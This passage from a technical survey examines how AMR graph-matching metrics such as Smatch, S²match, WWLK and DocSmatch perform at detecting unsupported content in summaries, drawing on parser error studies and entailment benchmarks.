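| The committee approved the merger | The committee approved the merger | Wrong sense number for "approved" in one graph | False alarm |
| The mechanic ran to the centrifuge and turned it off | The mechanic turned off the centrifuge | "It" gets its own node in the source's graph | False alarm |
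| The committee approved the merger | The committee did not approve the merger | No :polarity edge in the summary's graph | Hidden error |
| The professor observed the army with the binoculars | The professor observed the army that had the binoculars | The source's graph gives the binoculars to the army | Hidden error |

In the centrifuge example, the summary's graph has five triples, three for concepts and two for edges. Its centrifuge node can pair with the source's centrifuge node, which matches the concept but loses the ARG1 edge. It can instead pair with the node for "it", which matches the edge but loses the concept. Precision is 4/5 either way. A summary that named the wrong machine would also get 4/5 against a correct source graph.

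### Small mistakes that change the meaning

A graph can get a high Smatch score and still misrepresent the sentence, because a single wrong triple can change the meaning. Groschwitz, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AMR Parsing is Far from Solved*, use a longer version of the centrifuge sentence, in which the mechanic runs "across the room to the centrifuge". A parser that wrongly attached "to the centrifuge" to the room instead of the running, but got everything else right, would still score 92 out of 100.

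*An Incremental Parser for Abstract Meaning Representation* (2016) gives a more extreme example, comparing two parses of the same sentence. One gets only the named entities wrong and has a Smatch score of 56. The other labels every edge outside the names ARG0 and scores 78, although a reader couldn't tell from it who did what to whom. Names affect the score heavily because they take up many triples. "The bird sings" has three triples, while "Jon Bon Jovi sings" has eight, six of which describe the singer and his name. Names are usually easy to parse, which raises parsers' scores.

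In *Better Smatch = Better Parser?*, Juri Opitz and Anette Frank had an experienced annotator check graphs from two strong parsers against the sentences themselves. One parser was built on BART and the other on T5, a similar model. They selected 200 sentences from AMR 3.0 and 200 from *The Little Prince* for which the parsers produced different graphs. The annotator accepted a graph if it was valid or distorted the meaning only very slightly. For the AMR 3.0 sentences, the annotator accepted 62% of each parser's graphs. For *The Little Prince*, the annotator accepted 58% of the BART parser's graphs and 69% of the T5 parser's.

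One of the rejected graphs scored 0.88. The sentence describes the narrator's amazement when an odd little voice woke him, but the graph leaves out the waking and makes the voice the cause of the amazement. If this graph represented the source text, a summary saying that a voice woke the narrator would appear unsupported. Two acceptable graphs scored only 0.2, partly because the human reference used an unusually specific sense of "look". No graph metric in the study, including Smatch, could reliably separate acceptable from unacceptable parses.

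These acceptance rates probably understate how often the parsers are right. Sentences on which two parsers disagree are likely to be harder than average, and the sampled graphs scored only 0.73 to 0.77, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for parsers of this kind on the whole benchmark. The study also had only one annotator. Even if the true acceptance rate is 80%, a source of 20 sentences would have about four graphs with a serious mistake.

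### Which mistakes parsers make

Groschwitz and colleagues built GrAPES, a suite of 19,590 test items that scores parsers separately on 36 types of difficulty. For most types, it checks only the relevant part of the graph, so easy triples elsewhere can't raise the score. AMRBART, the strongest of the three parsers they tested, has an overall Smatch score of 84 but does much worse on some groups of difficulties.

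| Group | AMRBART's score | Example of what the parser must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses and other ambiguous words | 89 | "Used" in "He used the tool" is use-01 |
| Names, dates and similar items | 88 | "Capitol Hill" is a name |
| Attaching phrases to the right word | 65 | Who has the telescope in "Sophie knew the journalist with the telescope" |
| Types of named things and Wikipedia links | 60 | "LA" is a city |
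| References that grammar settles | 57 | "I" and "my" are one person in "I raised my fists" |
| Rare and unseen words | 38 | "Centrifuge" gets a node of its own |
| References that need context | 36 | Whose coat it is in "Obama's VP said the president forgot his coat" |

The scores average different measures, so they are only roughly comparable. Even parsers with good scores make many mistakes. AMRBART assigns the wrong sense to about 10% of common ambiguous verbs even when it identifies the verb correctly, and the test set has about one such verb per sentence. All three parsers score near zero on senses absent from the training data, because sense numbers are arbitrary and a parser can't infer them. These errors would matter less if the parser assigned the same wrong sense in both the source and the summary. On an older measure of negation, AMRBART scores only 73.

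Boritchev and Heinecke classified the 50 English parses with the worst Smatch scores in a development set. The largest group, 42%, involved coordination, a category that covers words like "and" as well as wrongly split or joined sentences. In another 14%, the parser and the annotator had made different choices about reification, so the parses were not really wrong. Problem inputs, such as misspellings and overlong sentences, made up 12%. In one, the parser read "Thaks", a misspelling of "Thanks", as a person's name. Mistakes in the hand-made graphs accounted for 6%, and the rest were miscellaneous.

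Their coordination example is "There is an epidemic of fever and diarrhea". The annotator drew two epidemics joined by "and", one of fever and one of diarrhoea:

```
(a / and
   :op1 (e / epidemic :mod (f / fever))
   :op2 (e2 / epidemic :mod (d / diarrhea)))
```

The parser drew one epidemic with both diseases as its topic:

```
(e / epidemic
   :topic (a / and
             :op1 (f / fever)
             :op2 (d / diarrhea)))
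```

Both readings are reasonable, but at most four triples match, out of nine in the first graph and seven in the second, so the Smatch score is 2 × 4 / (9 + 7) = 0.50. If a parser represented the source one way and a faithful summary the other, the detector would wrongly flag at least three of the summary's triples as unsupported.

It would help to know which graphs to distrust. Kumar and colleagues had each parser produce several candidate graphs per sentence and measured how much the candidates differed, on the theory that disagreement signals a bad parse. They scored this signal on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding graphs at random and 1 is as good as discarding the worst graphs first. The signal worked best for SPRING, averaging 0.265. It usually worked better with three candidates than with ten, and for one parser it was worse than random with ten. A detector could use the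 signal to set aside some doubtful sentences but would miss many bad graphs.

### Facts spread over two sentences

Standard AMR represents one sentence at a time, but a source document has many. A detector can compare each summary sentence's graph with the graphs of individual source sentences, or it can first merge the source graphs into one.

Comparing sentences one at a time fails when a fact is spread over two of them. Suppose the source is "The engineer designed the bridge. She inspected it." and the summary is "The engineer inspected the bridge." The summary is faithful, and its graph has five triples. The table shows which of them match.

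| Summary triple | "The engineer designed the bridge" | "She inspected it" | Both sentences merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| instance(x, inspect-01) | No | Yes | Yes |
| instance(y, engineer) | Yes | No | Yes |
| instance(z, bridge) | Yes | No | Yes |
| ARG0(x, y) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARG1(x, z) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | 4/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |

Neither sentence supports the whole summary by itself. If the second source sentence were instead "The mayor inspected the tunnel", the same summary would be unfaithful, but its scores against the two sentences would still be 4/5 and 3/5, so a detector that compares the summary with one sentence at a time can't distinguish the two cases. Accepting any triple that matches at least one sentence doesn't help either, because all five triples would pass in both cases.

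Most detectors can't consider every source sentence equally, so they select the ones closest to the summary. FactGraph, for example, uses only a handful of source graphs for each summary sentence. In a long article about the bridge, a selector based on similar wording could easily miss "She inspected it", which shares just one word with the summary. Selecting more sentences makes this less likely, but it also makes unsupported triples more likely to match by accident.

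### Merging graphs with DocAMR

Merging requires knowing which expressions refer to the same thing, which is called coreference. AMR 3.0 includes 293 documents in which annotators linked the nodes that corefer across sentences. The annotators originally proposed merging all linked nodes into one, but this can distort the meaning. *DOCAMR* (Naseem, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "his hatred of cats" and "John doesn't like cats". The hating and the disliking are the same attitude, so they become one node, and the negation applies to both. The merged graph means roughly that John does not like or hate cats.

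DocAMR, their alternative, merges less. It has three main rules:

- If the linked nodes are names, they become a single node, which keeps every distinct form of the name.
- If a pronoun refers to something that another sentence describes or names, DocAMR drops the pronoun and moves its edges to what it refers to.
- Other linked nodes stay separate. If at least two remain, DocAMR adds a new node, labelled coref-entity, and connects each of them to it.

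In the bridge example, the second rule removes "she" and "it" and connects the node for inspecting to the engineer and the bridge. All five summary triples now match. With the mayor and the tunnel, precision stays at 4/5, so precision against the merged graph distinguishes the faithful summary from the unfaithful one.

The third rule preserves meaning more safely but helps a detector less. If the second sentence were "The woman inspected the structure", DocAMR would link the woman to the engineer and the structure to the bridge, but the edges from the node for inspecting would still lead to "woman" and "structure", so the summary would again score 4/5 under plain Smatch. To find the match, the detector would have to follow the coref-entity links itself. Of the 12,513 linked nodes in the training documents, 4,456 are pronouns and 2,917 are names, and the third rule covers the rest, about 41%.

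A detector also has to find the coreferences automatically. Naseem and colleagues combined StructBART, a sentence parser, with AllenNLP's coreference system and tested the combination on nine documents. They computed one score for the whole graph and another for the coreference links alone.

| Sentence graphs | Coreference links | Smatch | Coreference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | None | 86.4 | 0 |
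| Hand-made | AllenNLP | 91.3 | 53 |
| StructBART | None | 67.5 | 0 |
| StructBART | AllenNLP | 72.0 | 50 |

Even with perfect, hand-made sentence graphs, the coreference score is only 53. But sentence parsing causes most of the overall loss, since replacing the hand-made graphs with StructBART's lowers the overall score by 19 points. The full system still scored far higher than the previous best of 44.3. IBM's parser also has a document-level model, which *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (2025) used to turn multi-sentence passages into graphs for language models.

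### Comparing document graphs with DocSmatch

The usual Smatch search is very slow on graphs this large. DocSmatch, which Naseem and colleagues introduced with DocAMR, speeds it up by limiting which nodes can be aligned. The sentences of the two documents must already be paired, and two nodes can be aligned only if they come from paired sentences. A node that belongs to several sentences, such as a merged name, can be aligned with a node from any of the corresponding sentences.

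Suppose each document has 20 sentences with 15 nodes each and no shared nodes. The restriction reduces the number of possible node pairs from 300 × 300 = 90,000 to 20 × 15 × 15 = 4,500. The measured savings are of a similar size. The table separately lists the two sets of human annotations for the development documents.

| Documents | Smatch, 1 restart | DocSmatch, 1 restart | DocSmatch, 4 restarts |
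|---|---|---|---|
| Development, first annotation | 927 s | 66 s | 244 s |
| Development, second annotation | 945 s | 41 s | 136 s |
| Test | 1,314 s | 104 s | 417 s |

With four restarts, the original program ran out of memory, even with up to 200 gigabytes. DocSmatch's restriction on the search had little effect on the scores. On the test documents with one restart, DocSmatch found a slightly higher score than the original program, 72.0 against 71.3. The unrestricted search could have reached the same alignment, so it must have stopped too early.

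The restriction also prevents accidental matches between unrelated sentences, which would help a detector. But it relies on both graphs representing the same document, so that their sentences correspond in order. A summary's sentences don't correspond to those of its source in this way, and Naseem and colleagues explicitly set aside comparisons between different documents. To use DocSmatch, a detector would first have to match each summary sentence to source sentences, and a wrong match would again exclude the evidence.

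## Adapting the comparison to the question of support

Smatch measures how similar two graphs are, but a faithful summary can differ greatly from its source because it leaves most of the source out. A detector therefore needs to check whether the source's graph contains the summary's graph, regardless of what else the source's graph contains.

### Precision instead of the F-score

Suppose a source has 200 triples and a summary has 10, all of which match. Precision is 10/10 = 1.00, but recall is only 10/200 = 0.05, so the F-score is 0.095. If the summary then gains two invented triples, precision falls to 10/12 = 0.83, but the F-score only falls to 0.094. The F-score depends far more on the summary's length than on its faithfulness.

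| Summary of a 200-triple source | Triples | Matched | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and faithful | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.095 |
| Short, with two invented triples | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.094 |
| Long and faithful | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.333 |
| Long and half invented | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.167 |

By F-score, the half-invented long summary is better than the faithful short one.

Switching from the F-score to precision needs no new algorithm, since the same alignment maximises both. The user only has to enter the graphs in the right order. *AMR Normalization for Fairer Evaluation* (2019) points out that swapping the graphs swaps precision and recall. Recall here would measure how much of the source the summary covers. Even so, Mansouri notes that most studies use the F-score as their main measure. Opitz, Wein and colleagues (2023) observe in *AMR4NLI* that Ribeiro and colleagues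 used a symmetric F-score for an AMR baseline when they tested FactGraph, although faithfulness depends only on whether the source supports the summary.

A very short, vague summary can easily reach a precision of 1.00, which is acceptable for a measure of faithfulness because a summary can be faithful without being useful. Accidental matches are a bigger problem. *AMREx* (Jayaweera, Youm and Dorr, 2024) compares the claim "Rabies is a ride at Six Parks" with a sentence describing rabies as a viral disease. The best alignment paired the ride with the disease and the amusement park with inflammation, and precision was still 0.46. A longer source gives more chances for accidental matches, so a cut-off that works for single sentences may be too low for whole documents.

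### Contained but not supported

Precision still does not distinguish events that happened from events that somebody only wanted. "The boy went" scores 3/3 = 1.00 against "The boy wants to go". Smatch software that adds a root triple gives 3/4, because the two graphs have different roots. This lower score does not reliably identify unsupported content, since a faithful summary also fails to match the root triple whenever its main verb comes from a subordinate clause of the source.

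Containment seems sufficient for entailment because an AMR graph can be read as a list of conditions that all hold. Banarescu and colleagues also write the graph of "The boy wants to go" as a logical formula: there exist a w, a b and a g such that w is a wanting, b is a boy, g is a going, and so on through the edges. If all these conditions are true together, any subset of them is true too. If the formula were exactly what the sentence meant, containment would therefore guarantee entailment.

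But the formula is true only if there is a going, which the sentence does not require. Negation causes a similar mismatch, because removing a :polarity triple reverses the claim, even though it is listed like any other triple. The table shows Smatch precision for graphs built as Banarescu and colleagues describe, without a root triple.

| Source | Summary | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The boy wants to go | The boy went | 3/3 |
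| The boy did not go | The boy went | 3/3 |
| The boy cannot go | The boy can go | 5/5 |
| The boy need not go | The boy must go | 5/5 |
| The boy doesn't think the team will win | The boy thinks the team will win | 7/7 |
| The boy went | The boy did not go | 3/4 |

All six summaries are unfaithful, and only the last one loses any points.

Negation also changes which details a summary can safely omit. "The nation defaulted in June" entails "The nation defaulted", but "The nation did not default in June" does not entail "The nation did not default", because the nation may have defaulted in July. All four of the summary's triples still match the source, so a detector would pass this unsupported summary. If the source instead says "The nation did not default", it supports the summary "The nation did not default in June", because a nation that never defaulted did not default in June. A detector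 would flag this summary, though, because the date adds three triples that the source lacks and lowers precision to 4/7 = 0.57.

AMREx shows what happens when a system treats containment as support. It checks claims against evidence, and scores each pair with a weighted average:

```
score = λ × Smatch precision
      + (1 − λ) × cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings
```

The evidence replaces the source, and the claim replaces the summary. A score of at least 0.6 counts as entailment. The system averages these verdicts over all the evidence for a claim, then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

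On FEVER, a collection of claims made by altering Wikipedia sentences, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the graphs. Its accuracy was 44%, against 88% for the baseline. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with a fourth label for conflicting evidence, λ = 0.9 gave the best accuracy, 50% against 49% for the baseline. By the paper's counts, 1,166 of the 2,156 items are refuted, so a system that always answered "refuted" would be right 54% of the time, more often than either AMREx or the baseline. AMREx also treats low scores as refutation, though the evidence may simply not address the claim.

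Two of the errors that Jayaweera and colleagues analyse show that AMREx can accept an unsupported claim and reject a supported one. The claim "Marnie is a romantic film" has a precision of 0.75 against evidence that calls *Marnie* a psychological thriller, because only the word "romantic" and its edge do not match. The embedding similarity is 0.70, so AMREx accepts the claim whatever the value of λ. The second claim is that *Wish Upon* came out in the 21st century. The evidence supports this by giving a release date of July 2017, but the date nodes have different contents, so precision is only 0.53 and AMREx wrongly rejects the claim.

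### Repairing negation and modality

One possible repair is to keep precision as the main score and add a check from source to summary for a short list of labels. After aligning the graphs, the detector would find the source event that matches each event in the summary. If the source event has a negation, a modal concept such as possible, or a governing verb such as want-01 or think-01, the summary event must have it too. This would catch the first five errors in the table of boys and teams while still allowing the summary to leave out times, places and whole sentences.

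The list of verbs is the hard part, because each verb has to be classified by what it entails. "The boy managed to go" entails that he went, "The boy refused to go" entails that he didn't, and "The boy wants to go" entails neither. The detector would also need a rule for the June example, where both sentences contain the negation and the summary is unsupported because the date is missing. And it would depend on how well the parser handles negation, which is one of the weaker points of current parsers.

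Giving negation more weight is simpler but catches fewer errors. *SMATCH++* describes a general form of Smatch in which matches can have different weights. If a :polarity triple counted five times, "The boy did not go" would score 3/8 = 0.38 against "The boy went", instead of 0.75. But a dropped negation would still not lower the score, since the summary would have no :polarity triple to count.

A more thorough fix would change the graphs. *AMR Normalization for Fairer Evaluation* mentions 2016 work in which Johan Bos translated AMR into first-order logic and found that a minor change to the notation would let it record the scope of negation accurately. A program could then test whether one formula follows from another instead of counting shared parts. The *IJCAI 2023 Tutorial Meaning Representations* (2023) lists distinguishing events that happened from planned, uncertain and unrealised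 ones among the requirements for understanding language. UMR graphs do mark certainty, so they would help with "The boy wants to go" if a parser could produce them reliably.

### Matching similar concepts with S²match

Rewording causes the opposite fault, a low score for supported content. "The man rages" entails "A person is angry", so a summary that replaced the first with the second would be faithful. But the man is the ARG0 of rage, while the person is the ARG1 of angry. Neither the concepts nor the edges match, and Opitz, Wein and colleagues report a Smatch precision of 0.

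S²match softens the comparison of concepts. Opitz and colleagues introduced it in *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles*. Each concept gets a word vector, a list of numbers derived from the company the word keeps in a large collection of text. Two concepts then earn partial credit according to the angle between their vectors:

```
Smatch:   match(x, y) = 1 if x and y are the same concept, otherwise 0

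S²match:  match(x, y) = max(0, cos(x, y)), or 0 if this is below a threshold τ

          cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)
```

Edges still have to match exactly. The program searches for the alignment with the highest total score, so partial credit can also change which nodes it pairs. The paper's example uses three sentences: "The cat sprints", "The kitten runs" and "The giraffe sleeps". Smatch gives each pair of sentences 0.25. S²match, with a threshold of 0.5, raises the score for the cat and kitten sentences to 0.39 and leaves both comparisons with the giraffe sentence at 0.25.

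S²match can also give partial credit to opposites such as "approved" and "rejected", which is a danger for a detector. Two annotators checked 100 pairs of graphs that S²match scored higher than Smatch did. They agreed that the newly paired concepts were similar or extremely similar in 68% of cases and dissimilar in 25%. In a summary, any of the dissimilar pairs could be an error that now receives credit.

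In one of these cases, the human annotator had represented "unusual" as the concept usual with a :polarity edge, while the parser had used the single concept unusual. S²match paired the two opposite words, with a cosine of 0.6, and this added 14 points to the score. The increase was correct, since "not usual" and "unusual" mean the same thing, but it came from ignoring the negation. S²match compares single concepts, so it can't detect that the two phrases are equivalent.

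S²match also made almost no difference to agreement with human ratings. Smatch and S²match both had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the ratings on 1,379 sentence pairs from STS, which are rated for similarity of meaning, and 0.64 on 8,416 pairs from SICK, which are rated for how closely their meanings are related. S²match only partly fixes the example of the raging man. Even if "man" matched "person" and "rage" matched "angry" perfectly, the edge labels would still differ (ARG0 and ARG1), so precision could not exceed 2/3.

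### Comparing neighbourhoods with WWLK

Opitz, Daza and Frank (2021), in *Weisfeiler-Leman in the BAMBOO*, proposed the Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Leman kernel (WWLK), a two-step metric that compares each node together with its surroundings.

The first step mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours:

```
x₀(v)   = the word vector of node v
xₖ₊₁(v) = ½ × ( xₖ(v) + the average of w(u, v) × xₖ(u) over all neighbours u of v )
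```

The weight w(u, v) depends on the label of the edge between u and v. Suppose, with made-up vectors, that "cat" is (1, 0), "young" is (0, 1) and the weight is 1. In the graph for "young cat", one round of mixing changes the cat node's vector to ½ × ((1, 0) + (0, 1)) = (0.5, 0.5). If the vector for "kitten" lies between "cat" and "young", the cat node is now closer to it. After K rounds, the program joins each node's original vector and all its mixed versions into one long vector.

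The second step measures how much work it takes to turn one set of nodes into the other. Each of the source's n nodes holds 1/n of a unit of material, and each of the summary's m nodes needs 1/m. Moving material from node i to node j costs the distance D(i, j) between their vectors. The program looks for the cheapest plan T:

```
minimise   the sum of T(i, j) × D(i, j) over all i and j

subject to T(i, j) ≥ 0
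           the sum of T(i, j) over all j = 1/n, for every source node i
           the sum of T(i, j) over all i = 1/m, for every summary node j
```

With the distances scaled between 0 and 1, the similarity of two graphs is 1 minus the transport cost of the best plan. A node can send material to several others, so WWLK can pair one node with a group. In one sentence pair, it connected the concept play-11 (playing music) with both "make" and "music". A computer can also find the best plan in polynomial time, unlike the best Smatch alignment.

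In this form, every source node must send all its material to the summary, so a long source produces a large distance even if the summary is faithful. For AMR4NLI, Opitz, Wein and colleagues made a precision version, which lets each source node send between zero and one unit. The summary needs only one unit in total, so this limit never matters, and each summary node can take everything from its nearest source node. The score is then 1 minus the average distance from a summary node to its nearest source node. Irrelevant source nodes don't lower the score. However, two different men in a summary can both be matched to the same man in the source, which Smatch's one-to-one alignment would not allow.

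Mixing helps detect a dropped negation. If the source says "The boy did not go", the minus sign is a neighbour of its go node and shifts that node's vector. The summary "The boy went" then matches less well, although it contains no triple that the source lacks. But a time or place attached to the source's go node also shifts the vector, so a faithful summary that leaves it out matches less well too. Ideally, a :polarity edge would shift the vector a lot and a :time edge very little.

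Plain WWLK gives each edge label a random weight, so Opitz, Daza and Frank also trained a version, WWLKθ, with one learned weight per label. They changed all the weights slightly in random directions, checked whether the scores correlated better with human ratings, and adjusted the weights accordingly.

### Agreement with human similarity ratings

To compare these metrics, Opitz, Daza and Frank built a benchmark called BAMBOO. It contains machine-made AMR graphs for sentence pairs from STS, SICK and a third collection, PARA, whose pairs people had marked as paraphrases or not. The data has four versions, the first of which is unaltered. In the second, a program reified edges, and in the third, it replaced concepts with synonyms. Neither change should affect the meaning. The fourth includes paraphrases in which the program scrambled the role labels of one graph, as if "The tiger bites the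 snake" had become "The snake bites the tiger".

The table shows Pearson correlations with the human labels, multiplied by 100. The last column averages all twelve combinations of collection and version.

| Metric | STS | SICK | PARA | STS, roles scrambled | SICK, roles scrambled | PARA, roles scrambled | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smatch | 58 | 60 | 41 | 48 | 71 | 25 | 51 |
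| S²match, tuned thresholds | 59 | 60 | 43 | 49 | 71 | 28 | 52 |
| SemBleu, single nodes only | 66 | 63 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| WWLK | 63 | 66 | 38 | 14 | 43 | 7 | 45 |
| WWLKθ | 67 | 68 | 38 | 55 | 75 | 30 | 55 |

SemBleu restricted to single nodes ignores the edges, yet it beats Smatch on the unaltered STS and SICK pairs. People's ratings of ordinary sentence pairs evidently depend mostly on which concepts the sentences share. But a metric that ignores edges cannot tell who bit whom, and plain WWLK is not much better on two of the three scrambled sets. Learning the edge weights fixes most of WWLK's weakness, while Smatch does well on role errors without any training.

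S²match was designed to handle synonyms, but it gained little even where a program had inserted them, scoring 56.7 on STS against 56.1 for Smatch. The benchmark also includes a version of Smatch that gives less weight to triples far from the root, on the theory that the core of a sentence's meaning lies near it. This version averaged 48, below plain Smatch. Names lie far from the root, so it gives less weight to the main difference in one pair of sentences, which is whether protesters clashed with police in Cairo or Kiev. Summaries often get such details wrong, so a detector should not discount them.

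Parser mistakes explain little of the remaining disagreement between the metrics and human judgments. When an annotator corrected the graphs of 50 pairs from each collection, the correlations rose by 0.3 to 2.8 points on average, depending on the metric. Most of these sentences are short, about ten words in STS and SICK, and parsers do worse on long ones.

Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022), in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, sorted sentence pairs by the single difference between them. For 877 SICK pairs with hand-corrected graphs, they rescaled the scores and human ratings to a common range and compared their averages.

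| Difference between the sentences | People | Smatch | WWLK | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Near-synonym | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Omitted or added phrase | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Swapped roles | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Smatch's scores are close to human ratings when roles are swapped, but Smatch barely lowers its score for a negation, which is only one triple among many. The reverse is true of WWLK. Both graph metrics handle the passive far better than BERTScore, which handles synonyms best. S²match is missing from the table because its scores were almost identical to Smatch's, which Zeidler and colleagues attribute to a high threshold for partial credit.

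They also tested their own metric, GraCo, which measures how closely related the concepts within each sentence are. A version that uses only the concepts that differ between the two sentences ranked negation pairs in the same order as people did in about 50% of comparisons, compared with 41% for Smatch. This is a poor result, though it was the best of any metric they tested.

Sentence embeddings agree with human similarity ratings much more closely overall than graph metrics do. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, compared the graph metrics with SBERT, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. SBERT had Spearman correlations with the human ratings of 0.83 on STS and 0.79 on SICK, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for WWLK and 0.57 and 0.59 for Smatch. SBERT took about a second for 1,000 pairs, while parsing alone took 31 minutes. But SBERT's similarity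 scores had a correlation of −0.02 with a measure of whether the two sentences' graphs agree on negation. Opitz and Frank then trained SBERT to reserve part of its vector for each aspect of meaning in AMR. The part for negation had a correlation of 0.33 with the same measure, and overall agreement with the human ratings did not fall. A user could inspect that part separately, though 0.33 is still a weak correlation.

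Similarity ratings are only indirect evidence about support. They are symmetric, and people can reasonably rate a sentence and its negation as closely related. A detector needs data in which people have judged whether one text follows from another.

### Testing precision on entailment data

AMR4NLI, by Opitz, Wein and colleagues, provides such a test, using five sets of sentence pairs from SICK and two larger collections, SNLI and MNLI. Annotators had marked whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the researchers merged the last two labels into "not entailed". An automatic parser produced the graphs, and an exact solver found the Smatch alignments.

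The study tested every measure in a symmetric and a precision version. Two of the measures use only part of the graph. One counts shared node and edge labels without aligning the graphs. The other, WWLK with no rounds of mixing, compares the nodes and ignores the edges. For comparison, the study included a BERT model trained on 500,000 SNLI examples and a hybrid that averages this model's prediction with WWLK precision.

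The AUC columns show averages over the five sets, where guessing would score 50. The last two columns show how many pairs were entailed among the 1% or 10% that each measure scored highest. For the untrained measures, these columns use the precision version.

| Measure | AUC, symmetric | AUC, precision | Top 1% entailed | Top 10% entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 67.2 | 70.8 | 88.4% | 68.3% |
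| BERTScore | 70.5 | 76.5 | 74.5% | 72.0% |
| Shared graph labels | 67.8 | 74.9 | 86.5% | 80.4% |
| Smatch | 67.0 | 73.0 | 90.0% | 74.2% |
| WWLK without edges | 68.7 | 76.5 | 85.3% | 82.4% |
| WWLK | 68.5 | 76.1 | 97.3% | 82.4% |

| Trained system | AUC | Top 1% entailed | Top 10% entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.3 | 84.5% | 76.8% |
| BERT and WWLK | 84.8 | 96.7% | 86.7% |

Precision outperforms the symmetric version of every measure by 3.6 to 7.8 points, whether the measure compares words, embeddings or graphs. This is good evidence for the argument for a directional comparison.

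The case for graph structure is weaker. Smatch precision is only 2.2 points better than counting shared words, and it is worse than counting shared graph labels without alignment. BERTScore precision, which needs no parser, does as well as WWLK. Removing the edges from WWLK slightly improves its AUC. On average, information about who did what to whom adds nothing here.

Including the graph's edges does help among the highest scores. The top 1% of WWLK's predictions, which would be 100 pairs in a collection of 10,000, were right 97.3% of the time, against 85.3% without edges and 74.5% for BERTScore. If a summary's nodes and their surroundings nearly all have close counterparts in the source, the summary is very probably entailed. The advantage over the version without edges shrank at the top 5%, where WWLK was right 93.8% of the time against 86.2%, and disappeared at the top 10%.

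A very high score is a good reason to pass a sentence, but a low score is a poor reason to flag one as unsupported, because a rewording like "A person is angry" can also lower the score. A graph metric might therefore work best as a first filter that clears the obvious cases and leaves the rest to another method.

The untrained measures were also more stable. Trained entailment models can learn to rely on accidental clues in the wording of their training data instead of properly comparing the sentences. Other researchers had selected 3,261 SNLI test examples without such clues. On these, the trained BERT's AUC fell by 12.0 points to 76.2, while that of WWLK precision rose by 0.4 to 77.7. The AUC for shared words also rose by 0.4, to 71.0, so the stability seems to come from the lack of training and not from the graphs.

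The hybrid also did best on this subset, with 83.1, although its score had dropped by 7.3 points. Across the five sets, it beat BERT alone by an average of 4.5 points. BERT had been trained on SNLI but not MNLI, and the gain was larger on MNLI. On the two MNLI sets, the hybrid scored 77.9 and 78.9, compared with 71.5 and 72.0 for BERT alone. BERTScore precision reached 74.5 and 77.5 on the same sets without any entailment training, so part of the hybrid's gain comes from compensating for BERT's weakness outside its training domain. The study doesn't report a hybrid of BERT and BERTScore, which would have shown whether the graphs were needed.

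These collections all contain pairs of sentences rather than documents and summaries. The first sentence of each pair is short, and the detector doesn't have to find the relevant passage, merge graphs or work out what "she" refers to. The results therefore show how well graph precision works once the right two sentences have been paired. They also depend on how often the collections contain pairs like "The boy wants to go" and "The boy went". If such pairs are rare, containment will look like a safer guide to entailment than it is.

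In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT models on MNLI and tested them on both MNLI and HANS. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Many are misleading, because the second sentence shares most of its words with the first whether or not it follows.

| Input to BERT | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Sentences and AMR written as text | 0.83 | 0.47 |
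| Sentences and AMR encoded as a graph | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| AMR only | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Guessing gives 0.50 on HANS, so none of these models learned to handle it. The model that received only AMR apparently learned to treat overlap between graphs as entailment, since it answered "entailed" for 98.3% of the pairs, compared with 94.7% for the model that received only sentences. The models that received both sentences and graphs answered "not entailed" for about 87% of the pairs.

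Min and colleagues found a similar shift when they added AMR graphs to prompts for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. Accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.87 on HANS but fell from 0.91 to 0.75 on MNLI. They attribute both changes to the graphs making differences between sentences more visible. This helped GPT-4o distinguish nearly identical sentences on HANS, but it also made reworded sentences with the same meaning look different, so the model rejected entailments that it had recognised from the sentences alone.

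## Smatch against word overlap and embeddings

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the most direct test of graph overlap on real documents and their summaries, using untrained Smatch as a baseline for FactGraph, their trained classifier.

### News summaries

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) introduced FRANK, the benchmark used in this comparison. It contains 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM) and the BBC (XSum). Annotators judged every sentence, and each summary's score is the average of these judgements, between 0 and 1.

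To score a summary sentence with Smatch, a program selects the 1, 3 or 5 source sentences whose embeddings are closest to it. It computes Smatch between the summary sentence's graph and each of theirs and keeps the highest score, so selecting more source sentences can never lower the result. The summary's score is the average over its sentences. Suppose the first sentence of a two-sentence summary scores 0.62 against its closest source sentence and less against the others. The second scores 0.28 against its closest source sentence but 0.55 against its third closest. The summary gets 0.45 if the program selects one source sentence for each summary sentence and 0.585 if it selects three.

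The table shows partial Pearson correlations with the human judgements. These control for differences between groups of summaries, so a metric's correlation doesn't rise just because it gives low scores to a group with many errors. FactCC is an entailment classifier trained on artificial errors.

| Metric | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Smatch, 1 source sentence | .07 | .09 |
| Smatch, 3 source sentences | .15 | .06 |
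| Smatch, 5 source sentences | .17 | .05 |
| Smatch against the reference summary | .05 | .13 |
| ROUGE-L | .09 | .17 |
| BERTScore | .13 | .19 |
| QAGS | .34 | .07 |
| FactCC | .36 | .06 |

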